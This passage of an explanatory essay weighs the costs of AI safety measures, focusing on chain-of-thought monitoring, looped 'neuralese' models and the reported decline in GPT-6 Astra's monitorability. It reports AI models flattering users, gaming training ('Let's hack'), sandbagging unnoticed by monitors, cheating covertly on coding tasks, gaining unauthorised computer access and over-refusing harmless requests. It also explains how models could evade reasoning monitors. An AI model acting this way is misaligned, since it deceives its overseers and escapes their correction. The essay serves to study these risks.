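The gain in safety is large, but so are the losses elsewhere. The model refused to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which only means stopping a program. The test deliberately uses harmless requests that look dangerous, so ordinary users would see fewer such refusals. The loss in mathematics is harder to excuse. About 10 of the 12 lost points return when the inserted stage is left out, which suggests that the architecture caused most of the loss. Feng and colleagues also blame their narrow training data and think more varied data would help.

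An observer can read the bit but not the reasons for its value, because an ordinary network sets it. Anyone who controls the model can also fix the bit at 1, and when this was done, the model refused only 39% of harmful requests. Feng and colleagues tried the design at one small size and do not know how it would scale.

Buyers who want control over a model can usually get it in simpler ways. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which prompting and ordinary fine-tuning often steered models better than methods based on their internals. The paper also points out that interpretability researchers have no agreed signal of success, whereas most machine-learning researchers have to show gains on a benchmark. Speech researchers had the same difficulty with explainability in the 1990s. A company can measure a 12-point loss in mathematics exactly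 but has no comparable measure of the understanding it gained.

### Scientist AI

Some proposals restrict what an AI system does rather than how it computes. In February 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, and colleagues proposed *Scientist AI*, a system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the available data. Another would answer questions by weighting those theories by their probability, and would report the uncertainty in its answers.

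The paper suggested using such a system to help human scientists and as a guard that checks actions proposed by other AI systems. Suppose a theory with a 90% probability implies that an action is harmless, and a rival theory with a 10% probability implies a 50% chance of serious harm. Weighting the theories by their probabilities gives a 5% risk of serious harm, so a guard with a 1% limit would block the action, while a system that used only the most probable theory would allow it.

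The proposal was a research plan and did not measure what the design would cost. Weighing many theories takes much more work than finding one good one, and Bengio's group hoped that neural networks could learn to approximate the result. In June 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea with about $30 million from donors, a tiny fraction of what large technology companies spend on AI research. Using Scientist AI as a guard looks cheaper than using it as a replacement, because a company could keep its existing system and pay for the added checks.

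### Tools against agents

In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued, partly on economic grounds, that systems that only advise will lose to systems that act. If a program finishes a task in one minute and a person needs nine minutes to check it, the program completes 6 tasks an hour with the check and 60 without it. If each check costs 5 dollars and one task in 100 contains an error, the owner pays 500 dollars for every error caught. An owner who would lose less than that from an error has a reason to stop checking.

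Gwern also argues that agents become more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem, and learn from the results to make better choices, while a tool has to learn from whatever people give it. If this is right, banning an AI from acting makes it less capable as well as slower, and the disadvantage grows as tasks become harder.

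Some later evidence supports the second argument. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 from the earlier trend would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. They think the likely reason is the spread of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. These models learn to make choices about their own thinking, one of the kinds of action Gwern had in mind. But a reasoning model can still be limited to answering questions, so the result does not show that a capable system must also act in the world.

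Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued the opposite in the 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Customers want particular jobs done, such as a translation or a bridge design, and separate services can do them, each with a limited task, budget and time. Drexler argued that even AI research could work this way, with one service proposing designs, another training them and a third testing them. Together, the services could do anything a general agent could, though none would need lasting goals of its own. Some could also take actions, as long as their tasks had limits.

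Drexler and Gwern disagree mainly about how much performance a system loses when its work is divided. Hearsay-II became much faster when its builders gave up some of the independence of its modules, and most of the agent teams that Fu and colleagues tested did worse than a single agent. Both results count against Drexler. In his favor, Mao and colleagues found that two agents sharing a log finished long tasks sooner than one agent did. Companies have turned language models, which began as text predictors, into agents that write and run programs, as Gwern expected. But they mostly sell these agents for limited jobs, which is closer to Drexler's picture.

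### Human feedback

Training AI on human comparisons is a safety method that spread across the industry within a few years. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people about 900 times which of two short clips looked better. They wanted to give machines goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down.

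OpenAI applied the method to language models in InstructGPT, which it described in 2022. People first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. Then they ranked the model's own answers, and a second network learned to predict their preferences by giving each answer a score. The difference between two answers' scores gives the predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring one. A difference of 1, for example, gives 1/(1 + e^−1), or 73%. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to earn higher scores.

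People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest InstructGPT, the extra training took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. The new models did worse on some standard tests of reading and translation, a loss OpenAI called an alignment tax, but mixing some of the original training text back in removed most of it. Users still preferred the new models overall, and OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT later in 2022.

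Companies would have had reason to adopt human feedback even if they cared nothing about safety. Its success is therefore limited evidence about safety, since companies had reason to favour the effects that customers could notice. People sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a true one, and a model trained on their preferences learns to flatter. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) object in *Interpretability as Alignment* that the method improves a model's outputs but leaves its internal logic unchanged.

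### Adding better examples to the training text

A newer method is also meant to fit easily into existing practice. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that language models learn to misbehave partly from text about AI systems that misbehave. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only the text about AI. For one model, about 1% of the training text consisted of invented articles, stories and lectures in which an AI system faces a tempting choice and behaves well.

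The researchers then gave each model questions with two possible actions. In one question, an AI system designing its successor could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the system's own. The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model with the added text chose it 9% of the time. The researchers had written the added text around those questions, so a second set they had held back is a fairer test. On that set, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing text about AI helped less, leaving rates of 31% on the first set and 22% on the second.

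The difference remained after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the two models then chose badly on 9% and 34% of the first set of questions. But picking one of two described actions is much easier than behaving well over hours of work, so these figures are weak evidence of how an agent would act.

The method lowered the average score on seven ability tests by at most 4 percentage points. With the invented slope used earlier, a 4-point drop would mean *k* = 2.5 and a delay of half a year, so even this loss may be noticeable in a close race. The method's main advantage is that a developer keeps the same architecture, software and chips and only adds training documents. Most of the benefit came from adding them in the last tenth of training, so a company can try the method on a model it already has.

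### Memory-safe code in Android

Software engineers have faced a similar choice outside AI. Programs written in C and C++ can read or overwrite memory they should not, and attackers exploit such mistakes. Languages that prevent this have existed for decades, but most of them check or reclaim memory while the program runs, and operating system developers would not accept the delay. Rust, which reached its first stable version in 2015, does most of the checking before the program runs. Google began supporting it for Android's system code in 2021.

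Google mostly left Android's old code alone and wrote new parts in Rust and other memory-safe languages. Memory errors made up 76% of Android's security vulnerabilities in 2019, 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025. In November 2025 Google reported finding one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, which it caught before release. Its C and C++ code had historically contained about 1,000 memory vulnerabilities per million lines.

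Rust also made development faster. Google's engineers undid Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and spent about 25% less time reviewing them. These are Google's own figures, and new code in any language may be better than old code. But they suggest that the safety tax had become negative for Google, much as it had with human feedback. Safe languages were a good idea long before 2021, but engineers adopted one for this kind of code once its designers had removed most of the slowdown and they could introduce it one component at a time.

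A developer can't replace a transformer in the same gradual way, because its layers are trained together. Building bridges between sparse and ordinary models, or adding a guard that checks an existing agent, is closer to what Google did than adopting an entirely new architecture would be.

### When buyers, courts and laws could change the choice

Funders have changed which designs engineers choose. DARPA chose to judge speech recognition systems by how many words they got wrong, and within two years researchers were moving to the designs that made the fewest errors. Sengupta and colleagues hope that auditors, insurers and large buyers will similarly push engineers toward interpretable designs. For example, a hospital could require a supplier to trace each decision to particular parts of the model, and an insurer could charge less for a system whose likely failures it understands.

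They offer this as a position and give no example of a buyer or insurer who has done it. They concede that the necessary tools, training and institutions don't exist at sufficient scale, and warn of "explanation theater", in which a plausible but untrue account of a model satisfies an auditor. A requirement that a model be "interpretable" would mostly reward good presentations until someone finds a measure of interpretability that is as hard to fake as a count of wrong words.

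Liability changes the calculation more directly. In the example of the nine-minute check, the owner stops checking when an error costs less than 500 dollars, but that figure counts only the owner's losses. If an error does 2,000 dollars of damage to somebody else and a court makes the owner pay, keeping the reviewer becomes cheaper.

The European Union's revised product liability directive may give traceable designs some commercial value. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants normally have to prove that a product was defective, but a court must presume a defect if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A company that can't explain its model's output may find this presumption hard to rebut. However, a traceable design could also hurt the company, since a readable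 record of what went wrong may help the claimant.

Such pressure can only outweigh a limited extra cost. Suppose a company spends a million dollars a year running a model. A design that needs 4% more computation adds 40,000 dollars, which a lower insurance premium might cover. A design that needs 100 times as much adds 99 million dollars, and few companies expect damages on that scale from one product. A law that bound every competitor would matter more, because companies could comply without falling behind each other. They would still fall behind developers in countries without the law, and legislators would need to be confident that the safer design worked before requiring it.

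## Readable reasoning and the move to looped models, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024 the leading language models have written out their reasoning before they answer, and their developers have read this *chain of thought* for signs of misbehaviour. Companies gave up almost nothing for this safety measure, because they already wanted the written reasoning for its effect on performance. If engineering selection determines which designs last, readable reasoning should survive while it helps models perform well, and shrink once an alternative does the same job more efficiently. In September 2026 a news site reported that OpenAI had started using such an alternative in its newest model, GPT-6 Astra.

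### Why models write down their reasoning

In a single pass through a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only if the model outputs it as text and then takes that text as input. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this text as the model's working memory.

A model with 60 layers can carry out 60 successive steps of computation before it writes a word. Each new word begins another pass through the layers, which can build on everything written so far, so by its thousandth word the model may have completed a chain of 60,000 steps.

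By 2022 researchers had found that language models solved more problems when told to write out their reasoning. OpenAI then trained models to do this. *An Alien Mind* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, dates the first convincing results to mid-2023. The company released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Its training rewarded good outcomes but did not grade the reasoning, so the model had no direct incentive to keep a bad intention out of its chain of thought.

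Oversight was a by-product of this work, but OpenAI noticed it early. According to Pachocki, the company hid o1-preview's chain of thought from users mainly to avoid pressure to make it look good, and secondarily to stop others from using it to train copies.

A *monitor* is usually a second language model that reads the chain of thought and flags anything suspicious. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training. Guan and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitors given the chain of thought did better than those given only the model's actions, and that longer chains were typically easier to monitor. Their score rewards a monitor both for catching bad behaviour and for clearing good behaviour. If it multiplies the two rates, a monitor that catches 80% of bad behaviour and clears 90% of good behaviour scores 0.72,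 while one that flags everything scores 0.

### The warning of July 2025

Korbak and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several other organisations, called chain-of-thought monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity". A model may write down its reasoning because it can't do the task otherwise, or only because it tends to. The first is the stronger safeguard, since a tendency can change. They thought that many of the most severe risks, such as covert sabotage, would probably require long planning, and that a transformer would have to do some of this planning in text.

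They did not claim this was a guarantee. The text might look harmless while the important reasoning happened inside the network, and some dangerous acts need little thought. Training could also make the text less informative. Heavy reinforcement learning might cause it to drift from ordinary English, and grading the reasoning might teach the model to write what graders like. Even grading only the final answers could affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

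New architectures were a separate danger. Researchers had already built experimental models that did more of their reasoning in internal numbers, and such models "might not need to verbalize any of their thoughts". Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results with each model and consider them when deciding what to train and release. They also asked developers to document any decision to go ahead with an unreadable architecture. They did not ask for a ban, and they accepted that a large gain in alignment might justify a small loss of monitorability.

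Pachocki, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project were among the paper's authors. Fourteen months later they were on different sides of the argument about Astra.

### How a looped model works

A looped model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before producing each word. Running 60 layers twice gives 120 steps of computation per word. The table compares this with two ordinary models, assuming that only the number of successive steps matters.

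| Design | Layers stored | Steps before each word | Words needed for 60,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 layers, run once | 60 | 60 | 1,000 |
| 60 layers, run twice | 60 | 120 | 500 |
| 120 layers, run once | 120 | 120 | 500 |

The looped model has the depth of a 120-layer model but stores half as many weights. Each word takes about twice as much arithmetic as it would without looping, which is worthwhile if the words are better or the model needs fewer of them. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes the commercial attraction as getting more performance from a smaller, cheaper model.

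Text is also a narrow channel. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits of information. An internal state of 4,096 two-byte numbers occupies 65,536 bits, and a looped model passes all of it to the next round. Much of that capacity may go unused, but the model doesn't have to reduce an intermediate result to a single token. However, people can't read these numbers the way they read text. Researchers call reasoning in this form *neuralese*.

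Engineers replaced recurrent networks with transformers because a recurrent network has to finish one word before starting the next. Looped models bring back recurrence without this limit. They repeat their layers on the same words instead of moving from word to word, so a graphics chip can still process a whole training text at once. Engineers therefore have little reason to reject looping on hardware grounds.

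Two rounds only halve the number of words in this example. With 50 rounds, the model could take 3,000 steps before writing anything, as many as the ordinary 60-layer model takes to write 50 words. Safety researchers worry as much about how many rounds developers will eventually use as about the initial move to looped models.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built Astra with *recurrent depth*, another name for looping. It cited an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* quotes the report's claim that the technique "obscures some or all of the AI's reasoning".

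Hashim reports that Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", and that Kokotajlo responded with a string of expletives. Pachocki replied that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought, and that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra used recurrence. When Hashim's publication, Transformer, asked for details, OpenAI referred it back to Pachocki's post.

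A factor of two is consistent with running a GPT-4-sized stack of layers twice, but not 50 times. It is also consistent with an ordinary model that has more layers. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's layer count, so outsiders can't convert the ratio into a number of steps. Some researchers objected to any move in this direction, however small, because they wanted a norm that no company trades monitorability for performance.

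OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and confirmed part of what the critics feared. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that chain-of-thought monitorability decreased substantially compared with earlier models. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), reports that the company called the decline serious. The card includes results from OpenAI and AISI, which tested Astra before release.

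| Measure | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of maths problem solved half the time with no written reasoning | AISI | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Obeyed instructions about how to write its reasoning | AISI | 48% | 93% |
| The same, for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens | OpenAI | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The first row is a *time horizon*, which rates problems by how long people need to solve them. Astra's is more than eight times Sol's, though AISI warns that the figure may be too high if some of the problems were in Astra's training data. The time horizon bears directly on necessity, since a model that can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning depends less on doing so.

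The other rows measure *controllability*, which is how well a model can shape its reasoning on request. A tester might ask the model to reason only in lowercase letters while solving a science question. That is harmless in itself, but a model that can do it might also be able to shape its reasoning to mislead a monitor. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, offered some reassurance, but the results for OpenAI's own model six months later removed much of it.

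Most of the fall in monitorability came from shorter chains of thought, which often left out the evidence a monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared chains of equal length, but Astra remained harder to monitor in a few tests. AISI found Astra's reasoning compressed but generally understandable, with more unclear phrases than before.

The monitors still worked for some purposes. In one test OpenAI gave Astra a secret maths task that required long reasoning, and a monitor with the full record of Astra's reasoning and actions always detected the task. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. This supports Korbak and colleagues' argument about necessity, at least for hard tasks. But when testers told Astra to underperform on purpose and hide it, OpenAI's monitors usually missed it, and the company doubted it could catch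 this reliably.

### Whether looping caused the decline

OpenAI has confirmed the decline but has not confirmed that the model uses a looped architecture. The system card's discussion of monitorability mentions "architectural changes" without describing them, and OpenAI is "quite confident" that these changes do not explain the increase in controllability. Controllability rose especially during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it.

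This statement concerns only controllability, whereas looping would be expected mainly to improve reasoning without words. OpenAI found that controllability and reasoning without words rose together but doesn't know why. To measure how much the architecture contributed, outsiders would need a version of Astra with the same training but without the loop, if Astra has one.

OpenAI justified releasing Astra anyway on the grounds that it behaved better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is relevant evidence, but Astra is also harder to monitor, so some of the difference could be misbehaviour that nobody detected. OpenAI also extended monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools, which it says takes a significant amount of computation. This suggests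 that the company was not indifferent to oversight.

In his essay of 6 September, which did not mention looping, Pachocki gave three reasons why OpenAI could rely less and less on the chain of thought. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better initial training has made them much more capable without written reasoning.

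### OpenAI's study of November 2026

On 10 November, OpenAI published a broader investigation, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026). It examined four influences: initial training on text, architecture, reinforcement learning, and training data written by other models. It measured their effects on two proxies for monitorability, the same two that had risen in Astra.

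| Change | Effect that Wang and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| Lower perplexity after initial training | Better reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Some architectural changes | Better reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the chain of thought |
| Training data written by models | Can increase control over the chain of thought |

Perplexity, a measure that Jelinek's group introduced for speech recognition, is lower when a model predicts text better, so every developer tries to reduce it. Avoiding looped models would therefore at most slow the loss of monitorability, because ordinary progress can make readable reasoning less important without anyone deciding to replace it.

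Wang and colleagues acknowledge that both stand-ins are imperfect. A model that could do without written reasoning may still write it, and one that can control its reasoning may never use that control to deceive anyone. But they conclude that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. This is a problem for OpenAI because monitorability is a core part of the evidence it uses to argue that its systems are safe.

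AISI has reached a similar view from testing models before their release. In May 2026 it warned that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode. On 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### Training monitorability back in

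Developers may be able to reverse some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) adds a training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning makes its output more predictable. This stage uses no monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to satisfy a particular one.

For each question, the model produces several chains of thought, each with its own answer. The program then calculates how probable each answer would be after each chain. The reward for a chain is

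reward = ln(probability of its answer after this chain / average probability of that answer after all the chains)

divided by the length of the answer. Suppose there are four chains and the answer is one token long. If the answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the others, the average is 0.25 and the reward is ln(0.8/0.25), or about 1.16. If the answer has a probability of 0.25 after every chain, the reward is ln(1) = 0, because reading the chain reveals nothing about what the model will do.

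Two further rules make the method safer. The program caps the reward for chains that are already informative, so training focuses on the least informative ones. It also penalises changes to the answers the model draws from a given chain. Without that penalty, the model could earn rewards by giving ordinary words private meanings.

Anwar and colleagues first had to make some models' reasoning less complete and understandable. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to reason more briefly, which saves money. Another language model rated how complete and understandable its reasoning was on difficult science questions, and the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training stage recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the saving in tokens. On competition mathematics, which was not part of that training, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the saving.

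A harder test used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, that the researchers had trained to cheat on programming tasks without revealing it. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating before the new stage and 37.4% after it, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Simply rewarding longer reasoning raised detection to only 3.9%, so length alone doesn't explain the improvement.

The experiments suggest that this method could give up only a modest share of the efficiency gains, roughly a fifth of the tokens saved on the science questions. They don't show that it would work on Astra, because the researchers knew what had damaged the reasoning in their tests, while OpenAI is still looking for the cause of Astra's controllability. Rewarding informative reasoning also doesn't remove a model's ability to work without it. Anwar and colleagues say that no training objective can guarantee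 that a model won't selectively conceal its reasoning.

### Disclosure duties

Constantin (2026) explains in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly turns the 2025 request for published results into a filing to the EU's AI Office. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The filing gives a regulator information that outsiders lacked in September, when they had to interpret an anonymous source and a social media post, though it doesn't prevent a company from building a looped model.

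Recent incidents have given companies another reason to care about readable reasoning. In 2026 OpenAI's internal agents gained unauthorised access to computers belonging to OpenAI itself and to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hashim reports a common view that better monitoring of the agents' reasoning could have let OpenAI stop them much sooner. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) use the incident to argue that developers must not make AI more capable in ways that make it harder to scrutinise.

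Constantin reports that Pachocki warned against a "race into unmonitorability". In his September essay, Pachocki calls for widely mandated safety standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. A common rule would protect a developer that gave up looping from rivals that did not. Pachocki also expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. If he is right, engineers could start selecting for monitorability, because a company that can't show its model is under control would have to delay it.

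### Capability limits measured by perplexity

On 30 November OpenAI's leaders proposed a more general limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. Pachocki suggested using perplexity as the measure. Laboratories could agree on a test text and a perplexity below which none would go without further safeguards.

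Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

A perplexity limit could help preserve readable reasoning, although its proposers had a broader purpose. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the LessWrong writer draganover (2026) gathered evidence that models with lower perplexity consistently do more without written reasoning, and called on all leading laboratories to publish the relationship for their own models. If the relationship is causal, limiting how far perplexity falls would slow the growth of unwritten reasoning.

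But the limit would still allow other changes that make reasoning harder to monitor. Draganover notes that architectural changes such as looping can further increase unwritten reasoning. If Kaplan is right about reinforcement learning, laboratories would also do more of the training that Wang and colleagues found can give models more control over their chains of thought. An agreement meant to protect monitoring would therefore need to limit both unwritten reasoning and this control directly, and laboratories already have tests for both.
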